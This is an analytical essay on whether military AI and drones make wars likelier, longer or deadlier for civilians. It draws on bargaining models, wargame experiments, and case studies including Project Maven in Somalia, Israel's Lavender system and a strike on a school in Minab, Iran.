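Dominic Johnson and colleagues tested part of this argument in 2006. Volunteers played in pairs over a computer network, each leading an imaginary country that claimed a border area with newly discovered diamonds. They could arm, negotiate or attack. Before starting, they predicted how they would rank among all the players. On average they placed themselves above the middle, so as a group they were overconfident, and the more overconfident players were more likely to attack. Men were more overconfident than women and attacked more often. Players with more testosterone expected to rank higher, but this link did not hold within either sex, so the study could not separate the hormone's effect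 from other differences between men and women.

The experiment supports the link between confidence and attack. It does not show that rehearsal raises confidence, because the researchers measured the players' expectations without trying to change them. The players were also not political leaders, and their decisions put no lives at risk.

Defenders of wargames reply that a realistic exercise exposes bad plans. In Millennium Challenge, an American exercise in 2002, the retired Marine general Paul Van Riper played the enemy and sank 16 warships with missiles and small boats. The organisers refloated the fleet and continued, so the exercise also shows how easily a sponsor can set aside an unwelcome result. An honest rehearsal can make peace easier. If it cuts one state's estimate of its chances of winning from 80 to 55 per cent, that state values the war at 35 after costs. The two sides then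 want a total of 95 out of 100, so a deal becomes possible even though the other side is still overconfident.

AI makes both effects easier to produce. An officer can run 10,000 simulated campaigns in which the neighbour fights on or gives up, depending on whether the officer is sceptical or enthusiastic about the war. The results the minister sees depend on who chooses the assumptions and whether anyone has the authority to challenge them.

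There is little direct evidence on how rehearsing wars with AI affects decisions to go to war. The closest experiments are the tests of automation bias in aircraft identification, but identifying an aircraft is very different from deciding whether to go to war. A better test would give officers the same war plan, show half of them one simulated campaign and the other half a summary of 10,000 simulated campaigns, and ask them all how likely the plan was to succeed.

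## Whether AI makes small wars more frequent or longer

Overconfidence can take a government into a war that better information would have prevented. Cheaper fighting could have the same effect even when the government judges its chances correctly. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, argue in four steps that autonomous weapons will make wars more frequent:

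1. Autonomous weapons take over combat jobs from soldiers.
2. Fewer of the attacker's soldiers die, so the war costs its leaders less support at home.
3. Leaders weigh that cost when they decide whether to fight.
4. They therefore choose to fight more often.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons will meet basic ethical standards and cause no more civilian casualties than conventional war does. They still expect less opposition at home to wars against weaker countries, and more low-intensity clashes between countries of similar strength. Better engineering would make these effects worse, because more capable weapons replace more soldiers. More frequent wars could also cancel out the saving in lives. If robots cut an attacker's deaths from 500 to 200 per war but the attacker fights three wars instead of one, it loses 600 soldiers instead of 500.

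The argument is about weapons that fight in place of people, so it applies only weakly to logistics and decision support. An enemy can still shoot down a pilot whose mission Maven helped to plan. Replacing 2,000 targeting staff with 20 saves a lot of labour, but few of those 2,000 were likely to die.

### Whether robots spare the soldiers who would have died

The best evidence that machines can take over dangerous jobs comes from Ukraine's supply robots. People drive most of them by remote control, so this first step of the argument doesn't depend on AI. AI matters when jamming cuts the radio link or one operator has to oversee several machines. Simmons-Edler and colleagues themselves wrote in 2024 that few countries had autonomous weapons, and only in limited numbers, but they expected such weapons to become central to warfare within perhaps five to ten years.

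Robots also protect only the people they replace. The American campaign against Iran began with air and missile strikes but still led to hundreds of American casualties. An enemy that can't attack the other side's infantry may be able to attack its bases, ships or embassies.

### Whether leaders count the dead

The link between military deaths and political support is well studied but disputed. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) cites research finding that casualties reduce public support for the leaders who backed a war, and other research finding that the war's aims and chances of success matter more. It also cites studies in which American presidents, officials and voters were more willing to send drones than crewed aircraft. When Iran shot down a US Navy drone worth $130 million in 2019, President Trump stressed that "we had nobody in the drone" and said a crew would have made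 a big difference. The United States responded with a cyberattack.

The philosopher Di Nucci, in *Drones and the Threshold for Waging War*, accepts that drones may make war easier to wage but doubts that concern for soldiers' lives is the reason. He looks for the explanation in domestic politics and international relations, using the Obama administration's drone policies as his example. A president might like drones because a strike attracts little attention or avoids a debate about sending troops. If Di Nucci is right, the case against decision-support software is stronger, because software that makes strikes quick and convenient to order could lower the threshold for war even if it did not save soldiers' lives.

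Governments also differ in how much they care about losses. Sauer and Schornig, in *Killer Drones*, argue that the interests and norms said to make democracies peaceful also make unmanned weapons especially appealing to them, and that relying on these weapons may make democracies more war-prone. A dictator who ignores the deaths of conscripts has less to gain politically from saving them. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, mentions wars in which leaders enjoy the benefits while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm. In such wars, AI reduces losses that the leader was already disregarding. The argument that fewer casualties make war politically easier is therefore strongest for elected governments considering a war they could easily avoid.

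### Cheaper war and the room for a settlement

Even if leaders respond to lower costs, they won't necessarily fight more often, because they may also bargain harder. Fearon's model, which also underlies the earlier example of two overconfident states, shows why. States A and B dispute a prize worth 1, such as a strip of territory. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability p. The war costs A an amount a and B an amount b, both as shares of the prize. On average, fighting is worth p − a to A and 1 − p − b to B. Both therefore prefer to war any settlement that gives A a share between p − a and p + b, a range whose width is a + b.

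With the earlier example's even odds and costs of 0.2 each, the range runs from 0.3 to 0.7 and is 0.4 wide. If robots cut A's cost to 0.05, it runs from 0.45 to 0.7 and is 0.25 wide. A lower cost of war leaves less room for a settlement, but as long as fighting costs something, the two sides can still settle and share what it would have destroyed. A would hold out for more, and its robots might then lead B to make a concession, which would not appear in any count of armed conflicts.

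The result assumes that the sides can divide the prize, that neither likes to gamble, and that both know there is one true probability of victory. In real disputes they may disagree about that probability, and a lower cost of war can then lead them to fight. Suppose each side believes it has a 65 per cent chance of winning. At the original costs, each demands at least 0.45 of the prize, so they can still agree. If A's cost falls to 0.05 and their beliefs stay the same, A demands at least 0.6. The two minimum demands then add up to 1.05, so no division satisfies both and they go to war.

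Lower costs can also make threats of force credible in minor disputes. If A has an even chance of winning an island worth 20 and the war would cost it 10, A expects no net gain, and B can safely ignore the threat. If the cost drops to 2.5, A expects a net gain of 7.5, and B has to take the threat seriously. Such disputes are the most likely source of additional small wars.

### When one side has to guess

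Fearon also analyses a case in which A doesn't know how much a war would cost B. A makes a single demand, and B either accepts it or fights. In the illustration below, the chance of victory is again even, and B's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.4. If A demands 0.6, it asks for 0.1 more than its expected share of the prize, and B fights if war would cost it less than 0.1. The table shows A's best demand at each level of its own cost.

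| Cost of war to A | A's best demand | Chance that B fights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.40 | 0.50 | 0% |
| 0.20 | 0.60 | 25% |
| 0.05 | 0.675 | 44% |
| 0 | 0.70 | 50% |

A gambles more when it has less to lose if the gamble fails. Fearon proves more generally that this game always carries some risk of war when A's cost is small enough. B can't remove the risk by saying it is willing to fight, because it would have a reason to say so even if it weren't. The fourth step of the political-cost argument therefore holds when governments are uncertain about each other, as they nearly always are.

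But the size of the effect depends on who gets the cheaper weapons. If B's possible costs fall by the same proportion as A's, to between 0 and 0.1, the chance of war returns to 25 per cent. If only B's costs fall and A's stay at 0.2, A demands no more than 0.5 and B never fights. This is the simplest case for letting weak states arm themselves. It assumes A knows that B has become harder to coerce, but software is much harder to observe than tanks.

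New technology can also give a state a reason to attack early. Powell (2006) shows that bargaining may break down when there is a large, rapid shift in power. For example, a government might expect its neighbour to have working drone swarms in two years. The neighbour can promise not to exploit them, but nobody can enforce that promise, so the government may prefer to fight while the two sides are still evenly matched. This remains a theoretical possibility for AI.

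### What officers did after losing a drone

Lin-Greenberg tested how military staff react when an enemy shoots down a drone instead of a crewed aircraft. He randomly assigned 28 people with military experience to seven teams and gave each team 30 minutes to plan an American response. In the scenario, a fictional country called Katunia shoots down an American reconnaissance aircraft flying over an ally. Four teams lost an unarmed Predator drone, and the other three lost an MC-12 aeroplane and its crew of four.

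All three teams that lost a crew recommended a military strike, while none of the four drone teams did. If the type of aircraft had made no difference, the chance that the three teams recommending a strike would be exactly those that lost a crew was 1 in 35. "We are not going to war over a Predator," one officer concluded, whereas an Army colonel whose team had lost the crewed aircraft said, "The gloves are off." The drone teams still wanted to deter further attacks, with measures such as diplomatic protests, fighter escorts or a show of force.

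A survey of 158 American officers gave similar results. The officers preferred milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot was rescued, so deaths alone do not explain the difference. Russia's responses to Turkey in 2015 fit this pattern. Russia publicly ignored Turkey's shooting down of a Russian drone, but after Turkey shot down a Russian jet a month later, Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels in Syria.

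These findings challenge the assumption that more frequent use of force must lead to bigger wars, but they don't show that force will be used less often. The wargames began after the United States had sent the aircraft, so they could not test whether having drones makes a government more likely to send one. In another game, Lin-Greenberg found that leaders may be more inclined to shoot down a drone if they expect no retaliation. NATO countries typically try to shoot down Russian drones that cross their borders, but they intercepted, and did not shoot down, the three Russian fighters that entered Estonian airspace in September 2025. According to MIT SHASS's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, Lin-Greenberg's later book concludes that drones have widened the range of situations in which leaders use force, but that the resulting confrontations have often stayed limited.

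How far this applies to AI depends on what the AI does. An autonomous aircraft has no crew either, so its loss should provoke a similarly mild response. The games don't show how states would respond to a strike that kills people on the ground, whether a person or a program chose the target. They also provide little evidence about planning software, since a crewed jet still has a crew when software writes its orders. Lin-Greenberg treats the effects of more autonomous drones as an open question. His players were Americans with military backgrounds, and a president facing an election might react differently.

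### Whether countries with drones fight more

*The Small-State Drone Advantage* (Hung, 2024), a master's thesis at Duke University, found no direct link between owning drones and either more or less conflict among small states between 2000 and 2020. Hung argued that armed drones would protect small states and so reduce conflict, but also considered the possibility that drones would embolden them. If drones made war much more tempting, countries that acquired them should get into more conflicts.

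That result is weak evidence that drones have no effect. Deterrent and emboldening effects could cancel out in the average. Countries with territorial disputes or terrorism problems are more likely to seek armed drones, so it is hard to separate the effect of the drones from the reason for buying them. The data also end several years before AI guidance spread widely in Ukraine.

Research on terrorism has produced clearer results, though they seem to conflict. *Do armed drones counter terrorism or are they counterproductive* extended the debate from Pakistan to the eighteen countries that had armed drones. According to a summary by the MIT Center for International Studies, getting armed drones reduced terrorist attacks by about 35 per cent a year and deaths from terrorism by about 75 per cent, although the numbers varied with the statistical model. *The drawbacks of drones* (Gartzke and Walsh,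 2022) found that American strikes that killed militants in Pakistan were followed by more attacks on civilians in cities and no fewer attacks on government targets.

Both findings could be right, because the first concerns safety in the country that owns the drones and the second concerns violence in the country where they strike. Together they suggest a version of the political-cost argument in which the intervening government's voters become safer while another country's citizens suffer more violence. Simmons-Edler and colleagues predict that opponents who can't kill an attacker's soldiers will turn to terrorism and assassination. In Pakistan, most of the additional victims were not Americans, so the violence would have put little pressure on Washington to stop the strikes.

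### Libya and Nagorno-Karabakh

Two wars in 2020 convinced many governments that drones could decide a conflict. In Libya, the Tripoli government used Turkish Bayraktar TB2 drones against the Libyan National Army (LNA), which was trying to capture the capital. The Africa Center for Strategic Studies' *Military Drone Proliferation Marks Destabilizing Shift in Africa's Armed Conflicts* (2025) calls the TB2 decisive in defeating that offensive. The paper lists both sides as drone buyers, so the government did not win simply because only it had drones. The TB2 is also remotely piloted, so the victory provides evidence about cheap air power and foreign help but little about AI.

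The claim that an autonomous weapon has already hunted people comes from the same war. A UN panel of experts reported in 2021 that drones and loitering munitions, including the Turkish Kargu-2, had been used against retreating LNA forces. A loitering munition circles over an area and then crashes into a target. The panel described such weapons as programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. It did not establish that a Kargu-2 had selected a target by itself or killed anybody in that fighting. Simmons-Edler and colleagues count the Kargu-2 among the most advanced weapons of its type, but add that governments and manufacturers are often vague about whether anyone has used the autonomous modes in combat.

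Azerbaijan fought Armenia over the region of Nagorno-Karabakh in autumn 2020. Schwartz, Chin and Bartos (2025) report in *How Drones Make Civil Wars Worse* that Azerbaijan's Bayraktar drones destroyed $1 billion worth of Armenian equipment. Azerbaijan also turned Soviet-era crop dusters into unmanned decoys. When the Armenians switched on their air defences against the decoys, they revealed the positions of their radars and launchers.

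Drone Wars UK's *States operating armed MALE drones* dates Azerbaijan's order for the TB2 to June 2020, only months before the war. Azerbaijan had so little time to train crews that Turkish contractors may have flown the aircraft. A state that lacks trained crews can apparently hire them along with the drones. The timing doesn't show whether having the drones made Azerbaijan more willing to attack or whether it bought them because it was already planning to. People probably made most of the decisions that an autonomous weapon would make.

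### Who gains from cheap drones, and what AI adds

Large armed drones have mainly helped governments and rebels with rich patrons. Kurtz, Lacher and Tull point out that few African governments used to have air forces that could give them an advantage over insurgents. A TB2 drone is a modest substitute. In Sudan's civil war, Iran supplied drones to the army, while the United Arab Emirates supplied Chinese models to the rival Rapid Support Forces, which had started the war without an air force.

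Small drones have spread much further. According to figures cited by Schwartz and colleagues, the number of states using drones rose from 16 in 2018 to 40 in 2023, and the number of armed groups that had launched a drone attack rose from six to 91. In Myanmar, an engineer with one rebel force built drones in a cave, using a 3D printer, parts from Chinese commercial models and advice from online chat rooms. Such drones helped to offset the military government's fighter jets. But Chávez and Swed found in *The empirical determinants of violent nonstate actor drone adoption* that groups which attack more intensively are also more likely to seek drones, so drones may not be the cause of a group's violence.

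Drones of this kind generally need a person to steer them by radio, and jamming that link is a government's cheapest defence. AI would add most where a government can do this. Ukrainian experience allows a rough estimate of the gain. A rebel group using $500 drones that hit 15 per cent of the time spends about $3,300 per hit. A $25 guidance module that raises the hit rate to 75 per cent would cut that to $700. If the module only doubles the rate, from 40 to 80 per cent, the cost per hit falls by about half, from $1,250 to $656. The cheap drone itself accounts for most of the increase in access, but guidance could make an existing arsenal two to five times as effective.

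Export controls on advanced chips are unlikely to stop this. Simmons-Edler and colleagues found that the computer in the V-Bat, an American drone that can fly in autonomous swarms, had about one forty-eighth of the processing power at which American export restrictions then began. They expect military training data to be a more important bottleneck. A shortage of such data would hold back a rebel group that wanted software to find targets by itself much more than one that wanted a drone to keep flying towards a truck its pilot had already marked. The 2025 follow-up by Simmons-Edler and colleagues lists weapons from Estonia, Iran, Turkey and Ukraine, as well as from the major powers, among the AI-enabled systems already in use.

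### Deterrence before a war, stalemate during one

Supporters of wider access argue that a weak state with good drones is a less attractive target. Stanford FSI's *Armed drones changing conflict faster than anticipated, Stanford scholar finds* describes political scientist Amy Zegart's argument that armed drones let countries make cheap and credible threats against opponents without them. *The drone revolution* treats Yemen's Houthi rebels as an early example of an armed group successfully coercing a state that had intervened against it. Drones can also reduce the danger of surprise. In 2016, Penn Today's *Penn Researcher Illustrates Impact of Drone Usage in Areas of Conflict* reported the argument that they could improve security along disputed borders by letting each side see what the other was doing.

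The argument that drones deter attacks has weaknesses. The threats Zegart describes work against opponents without drones, so they should become less effective as drones spread. Threats made with inexpensive drones are also as useful for extorting a concession as for preventing an attack. And hidden weapons don't deter anyone. If an armed group keeps its drones in a cave to protect them, they give the government a reason to hold back only once they are in the air.

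Once a war has started, the same weapons may make it harder to end. Schwartz and colleagues argue that better-armed rebels are harder to defeat, that foreign help, which drones make cheaper and safer to give, tends to prolong civil wars, and that constant surveillance stalls attacks by exposing troops who try to advance. They suggest that drones have lengthened Sudan's war by making the two sides more evenly matched, and that cheap drones made Ethiopia's government less willing to negotiate.

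A low running cost has a similar effect. A government might be able to end an insurgency by granting autonomy, a concession it would pay up to 30 to avoid. If the war costs 5 a month and the government thinks it could win in a year, fighting on costs 60, so it does better to concede. At 1 a month, fighting on costs only 12, so the government keeps fighting. In *Fighting rather than Bargaining*, Fearon (2007) identifies another obstacle to a settlement. A rebel group that accepts an offer reveals that it is weak, and the government can't credibly promise not to worsen the terms afterwards. Rebels who expect this have a reason to reject even a decent offer. Software that lowers the monthly cost of fighting doesn't make such promises more credible.

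Drones don't always prolong wars. The 2020 war in Nagorno-Karabakh lasted about six weeks. Schwartz and colleagues explain that drones can produce a quick victory when the other side has few of its own, weak air defences or poor tactics. An advantage for one side may therefore shorten a war, while similar capabilities on both sides may prolong it. But owning drones doesn't guarantee an advantage. Cannon's *Africa's Drone Wars Are Growing* concludes that they rarely bring victory in sub-Saharan Africa, and Modern War Institute's *Drones Aren't the Solution to Africa's Security Crises* describes jihadist groups advancing in Niger, which had bought drones.

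If drones both deter wars and prolong them, the total time spent at war depends on which effect is larger. A country with a 10 per cent chance each year of a 12-month war should expect about 12 months of war per decade. If drones cut the chance to 7 per cent but double the length, it should expect about 17 months. Deterrence would have to halve the number of wars to offset a doubling of their length.

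The case that AI prolongs wars is currently somewhat stronger than the case that it deters them, because observers saw both sides adapt in several wars, while successful deterrence leaves little trace. But Schwartz and colleagues argue from examples and offer no statistical test, and we can't know how long Sudan's war would have lasted without drones. A longer war is also not always the worse outcome. Ukraine's drones probably helped prolong its war by preventing a Russian victory.

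AI could prolong wars in more ways than it could start them. The argument that AI makes wars politically easier to start depends mainly on weapons that replace soldiers, but maintenance forecasts, supply robots and targeting software can all make another month of fighting cheaper, at least while missile stocks last. This matters most when a strong country is fighting far from home, as the United States is in Somalia, and few of its voters notice whether the campaign has ended.

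## Harm to civilians in Somalia, Gaza and Iran

A campaign that few American voters notice can still kill many people in the country under attack. Supporters of targeting software expect it to reduce those deaths, because better recognition should mean fewer mistakes. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) reports that Palantir told Airwars, a British group that records civilian casualties, that its technology is critical to protecting civilians in war. Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict is more cautious, saying in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* that AI could help armed forces improve their record if people remain accountable. The software that found the shepherd in under a second is an example of such help.

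Critics reply that commanders use faster software to attack more targets and check each one less. Vision of Humanity connects the goal of 1,000 decisions an hour with the Iran war, in which the Human Rights Activists News Agency has recorded more than 1,700 civilian deaths.

### Harm per strike and total harm

Both sides can be right, because civilian deaths per strike can fall while the total number of deaths rises. Suppose an air force carries out 100 strikes a month and kills 50 civilians, or 0.5 per strike. If new software cuts the rate to 0.3 but the air force increases its strikes to 300 a month, it kills 90 civilians. The monthly total would fall only if the number of strikes grew by less than two-thirds.

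The civilian death toll also depends on how long the war lasts. At 50 deaths a month, a 12-month war kills 600 civilians. If the extra strikes raised the rate to 90 a month but ended the war in six months, 540 would die. Supporters of fast targeting therefore need to show either that the number of strikes stays under control or that more strikes end wars sooner.

### Somalia before and after Maven

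Project Maven's recognition software reached Baledogle, a Somali airbase used by American special forces, in December 2017. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), a study for Airwars, examined what happened to civilians afterwards. Bot Mutiny gives the study's counts for the two years on either side of that date, which can be used to calculate deaths per strike.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
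| --- | --- | --- |
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reports of civilians killed or injured | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Deaths roughly tripled, mainly because the number of strikes more than doubled. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The additional strikes account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher rate accounts for the other 19.

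The rise in the rate, from one in seven (about nine of 64 strikes) to one in five (a little over 30 of 153), could be due to chance. Even if the underlying risk had stayed the same, a gap of that size would appear roughly one time in four.

*Appendix A* (2023), from a human rights institute at the University of California, Los Angeles, lists the material that Airwars uses for Somalia, including American and Somali news, military statements, Amnesty International's research, Somali posts on Twitter and documents released under freedom of information law. The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* (2020) compared Airwars' estimate of 71 to 139 civilian deaths since 2007 with an official count of two. The new study has at least 104 deaths in four years, so Airwars must have added or revised cases since. If reporters paid closer attention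 to Somalia after 2017, some of the measured increase could reflect better reporting.

A bigger difficulty is that the rules for strikes changed shortly before Maven arrived. In March 2017 President Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Officers had previously needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilian would be harmed. The administration loosened those rules and let lower-ranking commanders approve strikes. The armed forces also relied more on private contractors.

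Amnesty International counted 34 American strikes in the rest of 2017 and 47 in 2018, almost four a month in both periods. On that count, the pace jumped when the rules changed and stayed level through Maven's first year. It then tripled, with 24 strikes in the first two months of 2019. Maven could have contributed to this later surge, since the operators in Somalia had at first disconnected the software. But the timing fits the change in rules better than the arrival of the software. Airwars' "before" period also includes about eight months under the looser rules, so it isn't a clean baseline for either change.

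*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), The Intercept's version of the study, concludes there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The counts support that conclusion but do not show that Maven caused the increase in civilian deaths. The article acknowledges other causes and says the Pentagon's secrecy about which strikes used AI makes Maven's role almost impossible to establish.

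The study's clearest case is the 2019 raid in Syria on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. Maven detected a vehicle near the village of Barisha that American observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who told NPR that they were farm workers driving home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim. If he was telling the truth, the software correctly detected a vehicle and civilians died as a result. Better detection could have stopped a strike in the shepherd's case, but it protects bystanders only if someone then finds out who they are.

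Iran had fewer civilian deaths per strike than Somalia but a much higher total. Even if American strikes had caused all 1,700 civilian deaths, that would be about 0.13 per target across 13,000 targets, a quarter of the later Somali rate. The total would still be more than 20 times as large. Both counts are incomplete and the targets were very different, so the comparison is weak evidence of which software was safer.

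### Lavender and the rules for bombing in Gaza

Abraham (2024), *'Lavender'*, is the best-known account of Israel's Lavender system. The investigation, published in the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972, drew on six Israeli intelligence officers. They said the system gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. At its peak, it marked 37,000 people as suspects, though the number depended on the score the army set as the threshold.

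According to the officers, the army approved using Lavender's lists widely about two weeks into the war, after staff had checked several hundred names by hand. About 90 per cent of the people in that sample had links to Hamas. The other 10 per cent or so included police, civil defence workers, relatives of militants and people who shared a militant's name. If that rate held for all 37,000 people listed, about 3,700 had no such link. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. At that speed, one person could review the whole list in about 26 eight-hour days.

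The officers also said that in the first weeks the army permitted the deaths of 15 to 20 civilians for each junior militant, and of more than 100 for some senior commanders. A separate program, Where's Daddy?, reported when a marked man had entered his home, and the army often bombed him there with his family.

If the officers are right, the rule on bystanders contributed far more to civilian deaths than the error rate did. Suppose 1,000 strikes each kill the marked man and three civilian bystanders. With a 10 per cent error rate, 100 of the marked men are also civilians, so 3,100 civilians die. Halving the error rate would prevent 50 of those deaths, while cutting the number of bystanders killed per strike from three to two would prevent 1,000.

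Errors can also compound when several such programs are used in sequence, as Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute says of Ukraine, Gaza and Iran in Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*. If a list of suspects, a location tracker and an estimate of who is at home are each right 90 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, all three are right only 73 per cent of the time.

The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one. It said the system was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, that analysts had to examine each target independently, and that the army did not carry out strikes when it expected excessive harm to civilians. A database that combines everything known about a person can also produce a ranking, so the two descriptions of the software are similar, and the main dispute is over how officers used it.

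Later reporting supported the account of the bombing rules more than the account of the software. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that an order on 7 October 2023 had let mid-ranking officers risk killing up to 20 civilians in a strike. The army acknowledged that its rules had changed but said it had followed the law. In August 2025 The Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported that a classified Israeli database listed 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead in May, about 17 per cent of the roughly 53,000 deaths reported by Gaza's health ministry at the time. The army disputed the figures, and some of the other dead may have been fighters whom the database did not name.

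None of this reporting shows how many strikes began with a Lavender score. The Arab Reform Initiative's *Data, Decisions, and Death* argues that AI amplified existing failures and made them kill people faster, but did not cause Gaza's death toll. This fits the officers' account, because an army willing to kill 20 civilians for one junior militant still has to identify junior militants to target, and Lavender supplied thousands of names.

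### How a missile came to hit the school in Minab

The strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, began with an outdated database entry. The Defense Intelligence Agency had labelled the building a military target when it was part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base. Between 2013 and 2016, according to Just Security, the building was fenced off from the base and became a school with bright walls and playgrounds.

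In 2019 an American analyst recorded the changes in a digital intelligence tool. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that this tool had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected its entry.

The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the imagery was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) reports, from a Bloomberg investigation, that a commercial satellite image from 2018 already showed a football pitch and playground markings. A careful look at even the old imagery might therefore have revealed the school.

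By 2026 the Pentagon had cut its staff for preventing civilian harm by roughly 90 per cent on the orders of Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one, and no specialist in civilian harm reviewed the Minab site. After an order for an extensive assault came in late February, staff used Maven to prepare target lists in minutes instead of hours.

The war began on 28 February, a school day in Iran. The school announced it was closing, and teachers started calling parents. Many parents say they had half an hour or less before the attack. Airwars (2026) cites an injured teacher who said the first missile hit at about 11.16 and the second less than a minute later. Other accounts put the strike a few minutes later, and some mention a third missile. A Red Crescent doctor said the principal had moved a group of pupils to the prayer room, and that the second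 missile hit there too.

The death toll took weeks to settle because, according to an Iranian parliamentary spokesman, about 40 per cent of the bodies could not be identified at first. In April the local prosecutor lowered the total from 168 to 156. YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026) reports that a UN fact-finding mission counted at least 156 deaths.

| Who counted | Deaths | Details |
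| --- | --- | --- |
| Airwars, October 2026 | At least 157 | All identified by name; 123 were children |
| Prosecutor of Minab County, April 2026 | 156 | 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a foetus |
| UN mission, September 2026 | At least 156 | Mostly children |
| Iranian state media | 168 | Total before the prosecutor's revision |
| Iranian officials, cited in June 2026 | At least 175 | Higher total that The New York Times was still using |

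The lower figures are more reliable because they come from later checks. Airwars includes a death in its minimum count only if it finds a source independent of the government, and it still reached almost the same total as the prosecutor.

### Human error, software or both

The first American explanations pointed to human error. NPR's *Satellite images show Iran school strike hit more buildings than earlier reported* (2026) suggested on 4 March that a precision strike on the neighbouring military complex had hit the school, possibly because of outdated information. A week later, a preliminary US assessment found American forces at fault and the Pentagon opened a formal investigation, according to an NPR report on Michigan Public (2026). Officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran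 school strike* pointed out that reviewers who did not compare new satellite photos with old ones would have had little reason to doubt the label.

Bloomberg's September account, based on officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review, gave software a larger role. According to Erfan's summary, the officials blamed flawed intelligence, old imagery, staff cuts and overreliance on AI. Some Central Command staff had apparently expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not flag the problem at Minab. *Провал разведки и технологий* (Калинин, 2026), a Ukrainian summary of the same investigation, also lists outdated data, satellite images and Maven. Erfan's headline says that the Pentagon blames AI, which overstates the findings, because the officials named AI as only one of several causes.

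The March and September accounts are compatible. People let the entry go out of date, and others later trusted software to flag it. That trust is a form of automation bias in which reviewers take the absence of a warning as evidence that nothing is wrong.

According to CNN's sources, cited in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, the targeting platform did display alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and officials ignored them to save time. Perhaps the alerts flagged the entry's age but not the change to the building. If no warning appeared, better software might have saved the school, but if staff dismissed a warning, they needed more time or a rule that an unresolved alert stops the strike.

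Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data" or for spotting deficiencies in intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The first point is fair about the 2019 note, since Maven could not use a record that nobody had connected to the target database. It is a less convincing answer to the officers who thought the software was checking for them. Either they misunderstood the product or someone failed to explain its limits.

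Lawfare argues that the real problem is the Pentagon's flawed process for choosing targets, whether or not it includes AI. The Minab case mostly supports this view. The school was a fixed building that staff could have checked at any time in the previous ten years, so the pace of the first day can't explain why its entry was still wrong. But the pace did remove one of the last chances to catch the mistake.

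The strike is also an argument for more AI. Change-detection software might have found the new fence and football pitch if someone had run it on every building on the target list and read the results.

The UN mission judged the conduct of the strike more harshly than the American accounts did. AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the mission concluded the attackers had aimed at the school building, and that neither a stray missile nor damage from an attack on the base explained the destruction. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. It found the attackers reckless because they aimed at the building without properly verifying what it was, a failure it called "beyond mere negligence". It did not find that they knew the building was a school, as Anzalone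 (2026) explains in *UN Report*.

The mission made the same legal finding about a strike in Lamerd that day, which killed 22 people at a sports complex and nearby homes. Central Command denies responsibility for the Lamerd strike. The Human Rights Council discussed the report on 21 September, according to UN Geneva's *HRC 63- Human Rights in Iran* (2026). The report is not legally binding, and the White House and the State Department rejected it.

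CNN's Zachary Cohen reports that within a week of the strike, the first two stages of the military's damage assessment had indicated that the United States was responsible. Leaders then waited months to order the third stage, in which analysts review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. In September a Pentagon spokesperson said the matter was still under investigation, although officials told Bloomberg that the full report had been nearly complete for months.

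Palantir has already responded to overreliance on AI by adding more AI functions to Maven, Central Command's targeting software. They re-examine the intelligence behind a target, look for anything that would disqualify it and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers missed. This could work if the functions can read recent images and separate records such as the 2019 note, but not if they only recheck the same outdated entry.

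The number of alerts also matters. Suppose 400 of 1,000 targets rest on evidence more than five years old, and four of those 400 are now schools or clinics. An alert based on age alone is a false alarm 99 times out of 100, and hurried staff will soon learn to dismiss it. If image comparison narrows the 400 to 30 buildings that have visibly changed, including the four, staff have a much better reason to check each one.

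### The records that would measure AI's effect

Even the armed forces may not know which strikes depended on AI. After American strikes in Iraq in February 2024, Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, said that Maven had helped to identify the targets. One of the strikes killed a 20-year-old student, Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi. The Independent's *We want to use it for everything* (2026) calls him the first civilian killed in strikes that officials acknowledged were AI-assisted. Central Command later told The Independent's reporters that it "did not know" about AI's role. The military did not say until late 2024 that civilians had probably died, and did not confirm until July 2025 that one man had been killed, according to Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes*.

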